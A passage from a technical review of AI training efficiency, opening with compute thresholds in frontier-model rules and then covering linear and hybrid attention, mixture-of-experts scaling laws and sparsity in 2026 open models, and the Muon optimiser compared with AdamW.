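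The level of a cap matters as well as its duration. 机器之心 notes that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both use 10²⁶ FLOP as the threshold for their rules on frontier models. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used less compute, and since June 2026 the company has called for a threshold of 10²⁵. backslashN adds that Anthropic's count includes reinforcement learning, and worries that computing clusters too small for inspectors to monitor may soon be able to train dangerous models. Vladimir Nesov replies that "most" allows for exceptions, and that the strongest Claude models may well have used more than 10²⁶.

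A limit on research compute would reach further than a cap on single runs, because it would also cover the experiments in which developers find better methods. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues for such limits, using a model in which software progress is proportional to

(research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45.

In this model, progress becomes 3.5 times as fast if research labour increases tenfold while compute stays fixed, and ten times as fast if both increase tenfold.

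## Cheaper substitutes for full attention

Transformers outperformed LSTMs because attention keeps every earlier token available. This original version, called full attention, needs more and more computing resources as texts get longer. Many developers now use a less demanding substitute in most of a model's layers. Some substitutes use a fixed-size memory, as earlier recurrent networks did, but a much larger one. Others keep all the earlier tokens but use only a few at a time.

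### Why long texts are expensive

For each token, an attention head computes three lists of numbers: a query q, a key k and a value v. To process token t, it compares the query with the key of every token so far and averages their values, giving more weight to closer matches:

o_t = Σ w_ts v_s, with w_ts proportional to exp(q_t·k_s/√d),

where the sum runs over all tokens s up to t, and d is the length of a key. A text of T tokens takes about T²/2 comparisons per head, so doubling the length quadruples the work. The model also stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens in a cache. The cache grows in proportion to the text, and the chip has to read all of it to generate each new token.

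Attention accounts for little of the computation on short texts. In a standard layer of width h processing a text of T tokens, attention takes about 2hT operations per token, averaged over the text, while the rest of the layer takes about 24h². Attention therefore adds a fraction T/(12h) to the computation. For a text of 8,192 tokens, that is 17% at a width of 4,096 and 67% at a width of 1,024. A substitute for attention can therefore save a larger share of the computation on longer texts, but a smaller share in wider models.

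### A state of fixed size

Linear attention leaves out the exponential and the scaling of the weights. The output is then Σ (q_t·k_s) v_s, which equals (Σ v_s k_sᵀ) q_t. The sum in brackets is a matrix S whose size doesn't depend on the length of the text, so the layer can update it and discard the individual keys and values:

S_t = S_{t−1} + v_t k_tᵀ, and o_t = S_t q_t.

Each token now takes the same time and memory wherever it comes in the text. But this simple sum never removes anything. *Kimi K3*, an article from the developers of SGLang, software for running language models, gives the example of a text that places someone in Beijing and later reports a move to Shanghai. When the model looks up where the person lives, the layer is likely to return a blend of both cities.

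Mamba-2, the best-known recent state-space model, multiplies the old state by a number between 0 and 1 at each step, so that old content fades. Gated DeltaNet also corrects what the state already holds:

S_t = α_t S_{t−1}(I − β_t k_t k_tᵀ) + β_t v_t k_tᵀ.

The layer computes α_t and β_t, both between 0 and 1, from the current token. α_t sets how much of the old state the layer keeps. The term with k_t k_tᵀ erases what the state held under the current key before the layer writes the new value. With β_t = 1 and a key of length 1, the new value, Shanghai, completely replaces the old one, Beijing. Kimi Delta Attention (KDA), from Moonshot AI, refines this method by giving each dimension of the key its own decay rate.

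A state can still hold only a limited number of separate associations. Keys with 128 dimensions can point in at most 128 mutually perpendicular directions, and when keys overlap, reading one value also returns parts of others. But the capacity is far larger than an LSTM's. A KDA layer in Moonshot's Kimi K3 stores about 219 numbers per unit of width, while an LSTM stores two.

### Memory at 131,072 tokens

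*An Empirical Study of Mamba-based Language Models* (Waleffe, Byeon and colleagues at NVIDIA, 2024) compared three models, each with about 8 billion parameters and trained on the same 3.5 trillion tokens. One was a transformer, one used only Mamba-2 layers, and the third was a hybrid with 24 Mamba-2 layers, 4 attention layers and 28 feed-forward layers, which process each token separately.

The transformer's 32 attention layers each store 4,096 numbers for a token's key and 4,096 for its value. At 2 bytes per number, this takes 524,288 bytes per token, or 68.7 gigabytes for a text of 131,072 tokens. The table shows the same calculation for the other two, along with their test scores.

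| | Transformer | Mamba-2 | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention layers | 32 | 0 | 4 |
| Memory for 131,072 tokens | 68.7 GB | 0.12 GB | 2.2 GB |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 50.1 | 48.7 | 53.6 |
| Average over 12 short tasks | 53.2 | 54.7 | 55.8 |

The hybrid needs 31 times less memory than the transformer, but only a factor of about 8 comes from having fewer attention layers. The other factor of 4 comes from letting groups of attention heads share keys and values, which a transformer can also do. The 31-fold saving is therefore partly due to comparing the hybrid with an older transformer design that lacks this sharing.

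Waleffe and colleagues predicted that the hybrid would generate text up to 8 times faster than the transformer on long sequences and about equally fast on short ones.

### What a fixed state loses

To test exact recall, Waleffe and colleagues gave their models a list of random names and phone numbers and asked for one of the numbers. The transformer answered almost perfectly up to 4,096 tokens, the length it was trained on. The pure Mamba models began to make mistakes at about 500 tokens, and training on three times as much data did not fix this. Their wrong answers often had several correct digits in the right places.

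A shortage of raw storage can't explain such early failures. According to *Beyond State Capacity* (2026), the NVIDIA model reads each digit as a separate token, so 500 tokens hold fewer than 40 phone numbers, or about 1,300 bits, while the model's state has room for over 900 million bits. The model has difficulty storing each number so that it can be retrieved separately, before the prompt specifies which one is needed. When Waleffe and colleagues named the person before showing the list, the Mamba models did better but still failed on lists well within their training length.

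On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, Mamba-2 scored 17 points below the transformer after 1.1 trillion training tokens but only 1.4 points below after 3.5 trillion. The less-trained version did nearly as well as the transformer when it didn't have to pick a letter from A to D, so it had the knowledge but had not yet learned the format. Its weakness on phone books remained after the longer training.

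Adding a few attention layers to a model built from more efficient layers restores exact recall. After further training on long texts, one such hybrid looked up numbers perfectly in phone books of more than 150,000 tokens. In *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures*, Qiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) show that hybrids rely mainly on their attention layers to use distant text. In trained hybrids with 104 million parameters, they limited one kind of layer at a time to roughly the last 2,048 tokens. Predictions on long texts became much worse when they limited the attention layers but hardly changed when they limited the efficient layers, even recurrent ones that could in principle carry information from any distance.

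### Comparing loss as models grow

The old LSTM fell further behind transformers as compute rose, but its modern relatives do not. In *xLSTM Scaling Laws*, Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025) trained 292 transformers and 380 xLSTMs, which are recurrent networks with a matrix as their state. The models had 80 million to 7 billion parameters and were trained on 2 billion to 2 trillion tokens. At every compute budget from about 3 × 10¹⁸ to 8.5 × 10²² FLOP, the best xLSTM had a lower loss than the best transformer.

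At the same size, compute-optimal models of both kinds reached about the same loss. The xLSTM's advantage came from needing less computation per token, so the same compute budget could train a larger model. By the formula T/(12h), this advantage should narrow as models get wider unless the texts get longer too. Beck and colleagues trained both kinds of model with a recipe designed for xLSTM, and several of them work at NXAI, the company that develops it. They measured loss and speed but not recall, which can differ widely between models with similar average loss, as the phone-book test showed.

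The type of efficient layer used in a hybrid model hardly affects loss. Qiao and colleagues compared full attention with six hybrids that replaced it in every second layer with something more efficient. Three hybrids used recurrent layers, and three used sliding windows, which apply attention only to the most recent 128, 512 or 2,048 tokens. Scaling laws fitted to models with 15 to 65 million parameters gave nearly identical losses for all seven designs. The researchers also trained two of the designs at 477 million parameters, and the losses agreed with the prediction.

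The models differed more at first on predictions that depend on distant text. The hybrid with the largest window learned long-range retrieval most slowly, probably because most words could be predicted from nearby text, so developing retrieval in its full-attention layers would have improved its predictions less. The differences nearly disappeared with enough training, up to 1,000 tokens per parameter.

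That may take more training than large models get. *M²RNN* (2026) compares hybrids on long-text tasks at two sizes. With 410 million parameters, a Gated DeltaNet hybrid scored 15.4 and a Mamba-2 hybrid scored 10.3. In mixture-of-experts models with 7 billion parameters, the scores were 23.1 and 18.8, so the gap narrowed only from 5.1 to 4.3 points. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports that replacing Gated DeltaNet with KDA in models of 5 to 15 billion parameters lowered the loss by about 0.02 and raised mathematics scores by 2 to 6 points.

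### Kimi Linear

*Kimi Linear* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025), from Moonshot, reports the largest published comparison between a linear-attention hybrid and full attention. The hybrid is a mixture-of-experts model with 48 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active, and has three KDA layers for every full-attention layer. Moonshot trained it and two competing models on the same 1.4 trillion tokens.

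| | Full attention | Gated DeltaNet hybrid | Kimi Linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (harder exam questions) | 47.2 | 47.9 | 51.0 |
| RULER (retrieval and tracking in long texts) | 81.3 | 80.5 | 84.3 |
| Frames (questions that combine several sources) | 60.5 | 58.7 | 58.8 |
| LongBench v2 (reasoning over long texts) | 36.1 | 32.6 | 35.0 |
| Average of eight long-text tests | 52.2 | 51.2 | 54.5 |

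The abstract reports a lead over full attention on all evaluated tasks, but full attention scored higher on Frames, LongBench v2 and a few others. The hybrid that used Gated DeltaNet as its linear layer also had a lower long-text average than full attention, so the result depends on the linear layer's design.

In a smaller model with 653 million active parameters, the 3:1 mix had a modest benefit, lowering validation loss by about 0.02 compared with full attention. Using 15 KDA layers for every attention layer gave a higher loss than full attention. *Kimi Linear* also reports that the hybrid trained more efficiently than full attention across five sizes, up to 1.7 billion active parameters. That comparison probably doesn't overstate the hybrid's advantage, since the researchers tuned the training settings for full attention and reused them for the hybrid.

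The large gains are in speed and memory on long texts. Zhang and colleagues report that the hybrid's cache is up to 75% smaller, as expected when three quarters of the layers don't need one. They also report that it generates up to six times as many tokens per second as full attention with a context of a million tokens. The hybrid took about as long as full attention to process prompts of 4,000 to 16,000 tokens.

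### Why MiniMax went back to full attention

The Chinese company MiniMax built MiniMax-Text-01 as a hybrid of full attention and Lightning Attention, a linear method in which old content fades at a fixed rate. In October 2025 it released a later model, M2, with full attention in every layer. M2 has 229.9 billion parameters and 62 layers, according to Raschka's *MiniMax M2 Technical Report Notes*.

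In an article explaining the decision, MiniMax (2025) reported that its small hybrids had matched full attention on the usual benchmarks, including MMLU and LongBench, but that a larger one was clearly weak at multi-hop reasoning. Multi-hop reasoning means combining facts from different places, such as finding a report's author on one page and that person's birthplace on another. MiniMax then designed tests for this weakness and improved the hybrid until it seemed to match full attention, but did not know whether those tests would predict performance at a still larger size.

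The company's other reasons were practical. Linear attention was more sensitive to rounding errors, and its software was less mature and lacked good support for reusing computation when many requests begin with the same text.

This warning comes from a company that had built such a model and had no obvious reason to disparage it. But the article doesn't give scores for the weakness or the model size at which it appeared, so outsiders can't tell whether it came from hybrids in general or from Lightning Attention, which lacks the error-correcting step of newer methods. tscholak (2025), whose team was developing hybrids, objected in *Trouble in LA LA Land* to readers who took the article to mean that efficient attention was dead.

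MiniMax also tried sliding windows for M2. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) reports that every version got worse at retrieval, multi-hop reasoning and learning from examples in the prompt, even after further training on hundreds of billions to trillions of tokens. But these experiments converted a model that had started with full attention, and MiniMax suspected that the heads responsible for retrieval form early and hardly change afterwards. *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes a hybrid with 128-token windows and an attention sink, which lets a head give part of its weight to no token. This hybrid beat full attention on difficult reasoning benchmarks. Without the sink, it did noticeably worse on general benchmarks.

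Two papers give MiniMax's concern some theoretical support. *A Provable Expressiveness Hierarchy in Hybrid Linear-Full Attention* (2026) concludes that even exponentially many linear layers barely make up for fewer full-attention layers. *Improving the Expressive Power of Hybrid Sequence Models via Multi-Hop Retrieval* (2026) proves that, to chain lookups, a block with a single full-attention layer needs memory that grows with the size of the problem, however many recurrent layers it has. These proofs cover worst cases, and a large hybrid has many attention layers, so the proofs don't show that real questions exceed its limits.

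The published scores show a weak sign of the same problem. One of Kimi Linear's deficits on long texts is on Frames, which requires combining sources, but that deficit is under 2 points and could be chance. Waleffe and colleagues' hybrid also had trouble with three tasks that required answers from several documents.

### What the leading open models use now

MiniMax switched from full attention to sparse attention in 57 of the 60 layers of its 2026 model M3, according to *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (2026). A small extra component scores all the earlier tokens, groups them into blocks and picks the blocks with the highest scores. The main attention heads then use only those blocks and the one that contains the current token.

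The model keeps every key and value, so it can still look up an exact phone number if the scoring component picks the right block. For the same reason, this method does not shrink the cache, though it does save computation. The scoring still covers the whole text, but with operations that take much less compute.

*MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) reports that a 109-billion-parameter model using this method performed on par with full attention and used 28.4 times less attention compute per token at a million tokens. Running time improves less. *MiniMax Goes Sparse* (2026) cites company figures that reading a prompt of that length is 9.7 times faster and generating text is 15.6 times faster.

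Qwen, Alibaba's model family, has used both approaches. Qwen3-Next combined Gated DeltaNet with full attention, and the newer Qwen Sparse Attention compresses the keys before scoring them, so the search itself takes less compute. DeepSeek redesigned attention in its V4 models to reduce the resources needed for million-token contexts, according to genaiassembling's *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*. *Accelerating Long-Context Decoding in Large-Scale Hybrid LLMs Without Retraining* (November 2026) lists Qwen3.5, Google's Gemma 4, OpenAI's gpt-oss and Kimi K3 among the models that keep full attention in only some of their layers.

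Kimi K3, released in July 2026, is the largest of these hybrids, with 2.8 trillion parameters, 104 billion of them active. It has 69 KDA layers and 24 full-attention layers. SGLang calculates that a million-token request takes about 27 gigabytes on each chip for the cache, plus 54 megabytes for the fixed states. If all 93 layers used full attention, the cache would take 105 gigabytes. Both cache figures assume compressed keys and values, which are more than 40 times smaller than ordinary ones.

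Kimi (2026) reports that K3 converts training compute into performance about 2.5 times as efficiently as its predecessor, but that gain combines the effects of all the changes to its design, data and training. With K3, developers have also solved at least one of MiniMax's practical problems. SGLang saves read-only copies of the recurrent state, so requests with the same beginning can each continue from a private copy.

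### Which savings have held, and up to what size

| | Largest direct comparison with full attention | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Speed and memory on long texts | hybrid, 48 billion parameters (3 billion active) | large savings that grow with text length |
| Loss for a given training compute | recurrent only, 7 billion; hybrid, 1.7 billion active | slightly better than full attention |
| Exact recall from long texts | recurrent only, 8 billion; hybrid, 48 billion | poor without attention layers, good with them |
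| Multi-hop reasoning | MiniMax's larger hybrid, size not given | reported weakness, no published scores |

The memory saving follows from the design, so it should hold at any model size. The evidence on quality comes from models much smaller than the largest in use. K3 has about 35 times as many active parameters as Kimi Linear, and Moonshot has not published a full-attention version of K3. Its strong results therefore show that a hybrid can work at that size, but not what it loses relative to full attention. Developers whose applications combine facts from many parts of a long text should test that ability directly at the intended model size, because the standard benchmarks did not reveal the problem at MiniMax.

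## Mixture-of-experts models: a saving that grows with compute

A mixture-of-experts model saves computation on texts of any length, whereas sparse and linear attention save it mainly on long ones. It replaces the feed-forward layers, which hold most of a transformer's parameters, with sub-networks called experts, and sends each token through only a few of these experts.

### How routing works

Each mixture-of-experts layer has a router, a small matrix that decides which experts process a token. The token arrives as a list of numbers x, and the layer handles it in four steps:

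1. Multiply x by the router's matrix to get one score per expert.
2. Pick the k experts with the highest scores.
3. Convert those scores into weights g_i.
4. Run x through the chosen experts and add up their weighted outputs, Σ g_i f_i(x), where f_i is the i-th expert.

The next layer has its own experts and its own router, which makes a new selection for each token. Many models also have a shared expert that processes every token. Despite the name "expert", there is little evidence that each one handles its own subject. Li, Xuyang and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture-of-Experts Can Surpass Dense LLMs Under Strictly Equal Resource*, note that researchers have not yet seen clear specialisation even in leading models.

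The router learns through the weights g_i. Training raises the weight of an expert whose output improved the prediction, which also raises that expert's score for similar tokens. The router gets no direct information about how well an unchosen expert would have done. An expert that receives few tokens improves slowly and may then receive even fewer, so developers add a correction that spreads tokens more evenly.

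### Total and active parameters in DeepSeek-V4-Flash

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) gives the layer sizes of DeepSeek-V4-Flash, an open model with 284 billion parameters, 13 billion of them active. Each of its 43 layers has 256 routed experts and one shared expert. In each layer, a token uses 7 experts, the shared one and 6 of the routed ones. Each expert has three 4,096-by-2,048 matrices, for a total of 25.2 million parameters.

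| | Total parameters | Active parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Experts in one layer | 6.47 billion (257 experts) | 0.18 billion (7 experts) |
| Experts in all 43 layers | 278 billion | 7.6 billion |
| Attention, embeddings and the rest | about 6 billion | about 5 billion |
| Whole model | 284 billion | 13 billion |

At 6 FLOP per active parameter per token, training on 32 trillion tokens took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Training a dense model with 284 billion parameters on the same tokens would have taken 22 times as much. This ratio probably overstates the compute-equivalent gain, because the dense model would likely also be better.

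### The 2022 prediction that the benefit would fade

Clark, de las Casas and colleagues (2022), in *Unified Scaling Laws for Routed Language Models*, trained 168 models, some dense and the others with 2 to 512 experts per layer. The models spanned five orders of magnitude in size, up to 200 billion parameters in total. For each of three routing methods, Clark and colleagues fitted the loss L with

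log L = a log N + b log E + c log N log E + d,

where N is the number of active parameters and E the number of experts. The full version also lets the benefit level off when there are very few or very many experts.

For the best routing method, a = −0.082, b = −0.108 and c = 0.009, with logarithms to base 10. A tenfold increase in experts changes log L by b + c log N. This sum is negative for small models, so more experts lower the loss. It rises with N and reaches zero at log N = −b/c. According to the full formula, 128 experts make a model with 5 million active parameters as good as a dense model about 10 times larger. The factor falls to 3.6 at 1.3 billion active parameters and 1.6 at 100 billion, and the benefit disappears at 937 billion. For the other two methods, the benefit disappears at 85 and 83 billion.

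The cutoff is imprecise, because changing c by 0.0004 in either direction moves it to about 310 billion or 3.6 trillion parameters. It counts only active parameters, and even Kimi K3 has just 104 billion of them.

A bigger problem is that Clark and colleagues trained every model on 130 billion tokens. For a model with 937 billion active parameters, that is 0.14 tokens per parameter, while the usual compute-optimal ratio is about 20. They warned that the cutoff depends heavily on the number of tokens and should rise with more training. *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) lists five earlier scaling laws for mixture-of-experts models, and the one from Clark and colleagues is the only one that leaves out the amount of training data.

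### A growing advantage with longer training

Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts*, varied the number of tokens as well as model size in more than 100 training runs. They also varied the granularity G, which is higher when a layer has more but smaller experts. Their formula for mixture-of-experts models is

L = 0.47 + (18.1 + 2.1/G^0.58)/N^0.115 + 30.8/D^0.147,

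where N is now the total number of parameters, without embeddings, and D is the number of training tokens. For dense models they fitted

L = 0.47 + 16.3/N^0.126 + 26.7/D^0.127.

They then chose the best model size, training length and granularity for each compute budget. A mixture-of-experts model trained with 10²⁰ FLOP matched a dense model trained with 20 times as much compute. They predict that above 10²⁵ FLOP, a dense model would need more than 40 times as much compute to match.

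The growth is less certain than those two figures suggest. Recalculating from the rounded constants in the paper gives a gain of 19 times at 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP and 28 times at 5 × 10²⁵. The largest model in the experiments had 3.7 billion parameters, of which about 86 million were active, and took at most about 7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP to train. The prediction for 10²⁵ FLOP therefore extrapolates to more than 100,000 times the compute used to train that model.

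Krajewski and colleagues attribute the earlier prediction to the use of a fixed number of training tokens. When models grow but the data does not, they become undertrained, and the researchers argue that this hurts mixture-of-experts models more than dense ones. That is plausible, since each routed expert in a model like V4-Flash sees only about 2.3% of the tokens on average. But the researchers' own formula does not reproduce the effect. At 130 billion tokens, it gives a data penalty of 0.72 for mixture-of-experts models and 1.04 for dense ones, which keeps mixture-of-experts models ahead at every size.

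### Ant Group's efficiency leverage

Better evidence comes from the Chinese company Ant Group. Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Greater Leverage*, trained over 300 models with up to 28 billion parameters. They define efficiency leverage as

EL = C_dense / C_moe,

where the two compute budgets give the same loss. This is the compute-equivalent gain of a mixture-of-experts model over a dense one.

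They first searched for the best learning rate and batch size for each kind of model at budgets up to 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP, then changed one design choice at a time. With compute per token held fixed, adding more experts always lowered the loss, even when only 0.8% of experts were active, the smallest share they tried. An intermediate granularity worked best, and one shared expert was about right for large training runs.

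Their formula combines the three factors that matter most:

EL = Â^(α + 0.0167(log₂ G)² − 0.117 log₂ G), with α = 1.23 − 0.0761 log₁₀ C.

C is the compute budget. A is the activation ratio, the share of experts (including shared ones) that process a token, and Â is very nearly A + 0.0163. The paper does not specify the bases of the logarithms, but the bases used here reproduce its stated results.

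For a model with an activation ratio of 3.1% and a granularity of 12, Â is 0.0473 and the two terms with G add up to −0.205. At 10²⁰ FLOP, α is −0.292, so the leverage is 0.0473^(−0.497), or 4.6. At 10²² FLOP, α is −0.444 and the leverage is 7.2. Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the leverage by about 1.26, whereas it multiplied the transformer's lead over the LSTM by about 2.4. Under this formula, even a vanishingly small activation ratio would not raise the design's leverage above about 14 at 10²² FLOP.

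The two teams define granularity differently. Krajewski and colleagues divide four times the model's width by the expert's width, while Tian and colleagues divide twice the model's width by it, so a granularity of 12 by Tian's definition is 24 by Krajewski's. This difference explains why Krajewski and colleagues found that finer experts kept lowering the loss, while Tian and colleagues put the optimum between 8 and 12. Krajewski and colleagues mostly tested values up to 16, which is 8 by Tian's definition, the bottom of that range.

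### A test with 0.85 billion active parameters

The experiments behind the formula stopped at 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP, so Tian and colleagues tested it with two larger models, both trained on the same 1 trillion tokens.

| | Dense model | Ling-mini-beta |
|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 6.1 billion | 17.5 billion |
| Active parameters | 6.1 billion | 0.85 billion |
| Training compute (FLOP) | 3.7 × 10²² | 5.1 × 10²¹ |
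| Average of 34 benchmarks | 44.0 | 45.5 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 51.1 | 53.1 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 23.7 | 29.8 |
| HumanEval-Plus (programming) | 35.4 | 51.8 |
| BBH (varied reasoning tasks) | 48.0 | 35.7 |

Ling-mini-beta used 7.2 times less compute than the dense model. This agrees well with the formula, which for Ling-mini-beta's actual layer sizes predicts a leverage of 6.5 at its own compute budget and 7.9 at the dense model's.

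The final losses were within about 0.01 of each other. That gap corresponds to roughly 20% in compute by the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues, so the test supports a factor of about 7 but not a more exact figure. The models have similar averages but differ more on individual benchmarks. Ling-mini-beta is 12 points behind on BBH and 16 points ahead on HumanEval-Plus. The HumanEval-Plus lead is odd because that benchmark adds stricter tests to HumanEval, on which Ling-mini-beta scored only 35.4, so the test conditions probably differed. Without HumanEval-Plus, its average lead shrinks from 1.5 points to about 1.

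The training curves support the explanation for the 2022 result. The dense model learned faster at first, and Ling-mini-beta caught up only after long training. But neither team repeated the 2022 experiment while changing only the number of tokens. Clark and colleagues also used a coarser design, usually with one large expert per token in every second layer, which may have contributed to the fading benefit.

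### A constant factor of 2 or a growing one

Forethought considers the constant gain of 2 in the reconstruction of past progress too low, and cites both of the later studies.

A factor of 2 is reasonable for a coarse design at a modest budget. The Ant Group formula gives these values:

| | 10²⁰ FLOP | 10²² FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| One eighth of experts active, granularity 2 | 2.2 | 2.9 |
| 3.1% of experts active, granularity 12 | 4.6 | 7.2 |

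The gain grows with compute in both rows, but better design matters more here than the hundredfold increase in budget.

That leaves a large gap between the two later studies, which give about 5 and 20 times at 10²⁰ FLOP. Tian and colleagues suggest three reasons: they define granularity differently, the earlier study's models were sparser, and it used the same hyperparameters throughout. The first two explain little of the gap, because their formula still gives only 5.5 times with one expert in 64 active and a granularity of 8. Poor tuning could have inflated the earlier figure, but nobody has tested whether it accounts for the rest. The lower estimate is more reliable because Tian and colleagues tuned both kinds of model at each budget and confirmed the prediction in a larger run.

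### Costs that operation counts leave out

All of these gains are in FLOP. Tian and colleagues acknowledge that they do not translate directly into time or money.

The most obvious drawback is memory, since a server has to hold every expert. 问舟 (2026) reports in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* that the parameters of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to K3, take up about 5.6 terabytes at 16 bits and 1.4 terabytes at 4 bits. A dense model with the same 104 billion active parameters would need 0.2 terabytes at 16 bits.

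The chips also have to read those parameters from memory. For a single token they read only the chosen experts, but servers process tokens from many users together. If V4-Flash's router picks experts independently and evenly for each of 100 tokens, the batch uses about 91% of the routed experts in each layer. The chips then read roughly 20 times as many parameters as they would for a dense model with 13 billion parameters. Only very large batches spread these reads over enough tokens.

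Large models spread their experts over many chips, so at every layer each token's data has to travel to the chips that hold its experts and back. *Joint Effects of GPU Server Topology, Parallelism, and Congestion Control* (2026) simulates 192 server configurations for Kimi K3. On average, communication took up 89% of the completion time for K3 and 96% for V4-Flash. The K3 times ranged from 0.23 to 3.55 seconds, so much of the delay depends on how the operator connects the chips and divides the work. These averages are from simulations and include configurations that a competent operator would avoid. Developers can also hide some of the delay by computing while data is in transit, as DeepSeek does.

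Very small experts add work for the router. In one test by Krajewski and colleagues, a model with a granularity of 16 trained more slowly in real time than one with a granularity of 8, because the extra routing work outweighed the benefit of finer experts.

Routing can also make training fail. DeepSeek ran into sudden jumps in loss while training its V4 models and traced them to extreme values in the mixture-of-experts layers, which routing seemed to make worse. One remedy was to choose experts with a slightly older copy of the network's parameters. This takes about 20% more time while it is active, so the training program turns it on only after a jump. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that nobody fully understands why the remedy works.

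Finally, mixture-of-experts models need more text than dense models. Tian and colleagues estimate from their fits that, with 10²² FLOP of training compute, the optimal amount of text is about 180 billion tokens for a dense model and about 320 billion for a mixture-of-experts model with 7.8% of its experts active. A developer short of good data may not get the full gain.

### Comparing models of equal total size

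Ling-mini-beta has nearly three times as many parameters as the dense model it matched. Li and colleagues asked whether a mixture-of-experts model can still outperform a dense one when total parameters, compute and data are equal. They trained nearly 200 models with about 2 billion parameters and over 50 with about 7 billion.

With total size and compute fixed, the best models had about 20% of their parameters active. At 2 billion parameters and 9.1 × 10²⁰ FLOP, such a model had a loss 0.0064 bits per character lower than a dense model of the same size and compute. A dense model with 1.8 times the compute had a loss lower by another 0.0049. Interpolating between the two dense models gives a compute-equivalent gain of about 1.4. Much of the larger gain in other studies therefore seems to come from the extra parameters that a mixture-of-experts model keeps in memory.

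Even this gain required 4.6 times as many tokens as the dense model used. To match the amount of distinct text too, Li and colleagues trained the mixture-of-experts models several times on the text that the dense model saw once. Repeating the text raised the loss only slightly, and the best mixture-of-experts models still outperformed the dense model. But the 7-billion-parameter model's MMLU score before fine-tuning fell from 32.9% to 24.6%, which is no better than guessing.

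The 7-billion-parameter comparison may also overstate the advantage of mixture-of-experts models. At equal compute, the dense model was trained on only 68 billion tokens, or fewer than 10 per parameter. A smaller dense model trained for longer would probably have done better. Li and colleagues found the same 20% optimum at 2, 3 and 7 billion parameters but trained nothing larger. Another study found that larger models should be sparser, so the optimum for frontier models is still unknown.

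### How sparse the leading open models are

The large open models of 2026 are much sparser than that. The table's Kimi K3 figures come from Yicai Global's *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*, and its A.X K2 figures come from *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026). A.X K2 was developed in a South Korean government project.

| | Total parameters | Active parameters | Active share | Routed experts per token |
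|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 284 billion | 13 billion | 4.6% | 6 of 256 |
| A.X K2 | 688 billion | 33 billion | 4.8% | 8 of 256 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 3.1% | 6 of 384 |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 3.7% | 16 of 896 |

Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose parameters Moonshot released in November 2026, has the same total and active parameter counts as K3. The active share rose slightly from K2 to K3. *Kimi K2* (2025) describes a model with 32 billion of its 1 trillion parameters active, or 3.2%.

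The extra parameters probably also help these models store facts. Before any fine-tuning, V4-Pro scored 55.2% on a test of factual recall, compared with 30.1% for V4-Flash. Their scores on BBH, a reasoning benchmark, were much closer, at 87.5% and 86.9%. V4-Pro also has nearly four times as many active parameters, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of total size.

An active share of 3 to 5% makes sense for a company that serves many users from large clusters, where each stored expert handles tokens from thousands of requests. A developer whose model must fit on a laptop is limited by memory and should expect a gain closer to 1.4 than to 7.

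## Optimisers, learning-rate rules and training stability

A better optimiser changes how a network learns, so that it reaches the same loss with fewer training tokens. Unlike a mixture-of-experts design, it does not change the network itself. The saving is therefore limited to training, and the finished model is the same size and takes as much compute to run.

For most of the past decade, developers trained language models with the AdamW optimiser. Its main alternative is Muon, which dates from 2024. Researchers disagree about how much training compute Muon saves and whether the saving lasts as models grow.

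### How AdamW and Muon change the parameters

After each batch of text, the training program calculates a gradient for every parameter, which is how fast the loss would rise if that parameter increased. AdamW then changes each parameter w separately:

w ← w − η · m/(√v + ε) − ηλw.

Here η is the learning rate, m is a running average of recent gradients, v is a running average of their squares, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Dividing by √v lets a parameter with small but steady gradients move as far as one with large gradients. The last term is weight decay, which shrinks every parameter by a fraction ηλ at each step.

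Muon changes a whole matrix of parameters W at once:

M ← βM + (1 − β)G, then W ← W − η · orth(M) − ηλW.

G is the matrix of gradients, M is its running average, and β sets how slowly the average changes. Any matrix can be split into independent directions, each with a strength called a singular value. The operation orth(M) keeps the directions and sets every singular value to 1.

Suppose the average gradient is steady, with rows (3, 2) and (2, 3). This matrix has one direction of strength 5, which acts on the sum of the two inputs, and another of strength 1, which acts on their difference. AdamW divides each entry by its own size, so its update has rows (1, 1) and (1, 1) and does not act on the difference at all. Muon's update has rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), which act equally on the sum and the difference.

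An exact split would be slow, so Muon approximates it by repeating a short series of matrix multiplications, usually 5 to 16 times. According to *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026), from the Qwen team, K repetitions on a square matrix of width h take about 4Kh³ operations. In a dense model, training that matrix on a batch of B tokens takes 6h²B operations, so Muon increases computation by a fraction 2Kh/(3B). With 8 repetitions, a width of 4,096 and 4 million tokens per batch, the increase is about 0.5%.

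Muon's advantage can shrink or disappear when optimisers are compared on running time. *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026) reports that Muon beat AdamW in every comparison on equal data, but that the standard Muon code took up over half the training time. On equal time, AdamW won on the two language models tested. *Scaling Muon for Diffusion Transformers* (2026) describes a similar problem in diffusion transformers with 1.3 to 15 billion parameters. Muon kept its advantage per step at every size, but its extra computation and communication cancelled some or all of it in running time.

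Muon needs less memory than AdamW because it stores one running average instead of two. Developers normally use Muon only for the weight matrices in the hidden layers and keep AdamW for the embeddings, the output layer and the normalisation layers, as Zhao (2026) notes in *Towards a Principled Muon under μP*.

### A gain that fell from 1.4 to 1.1 times

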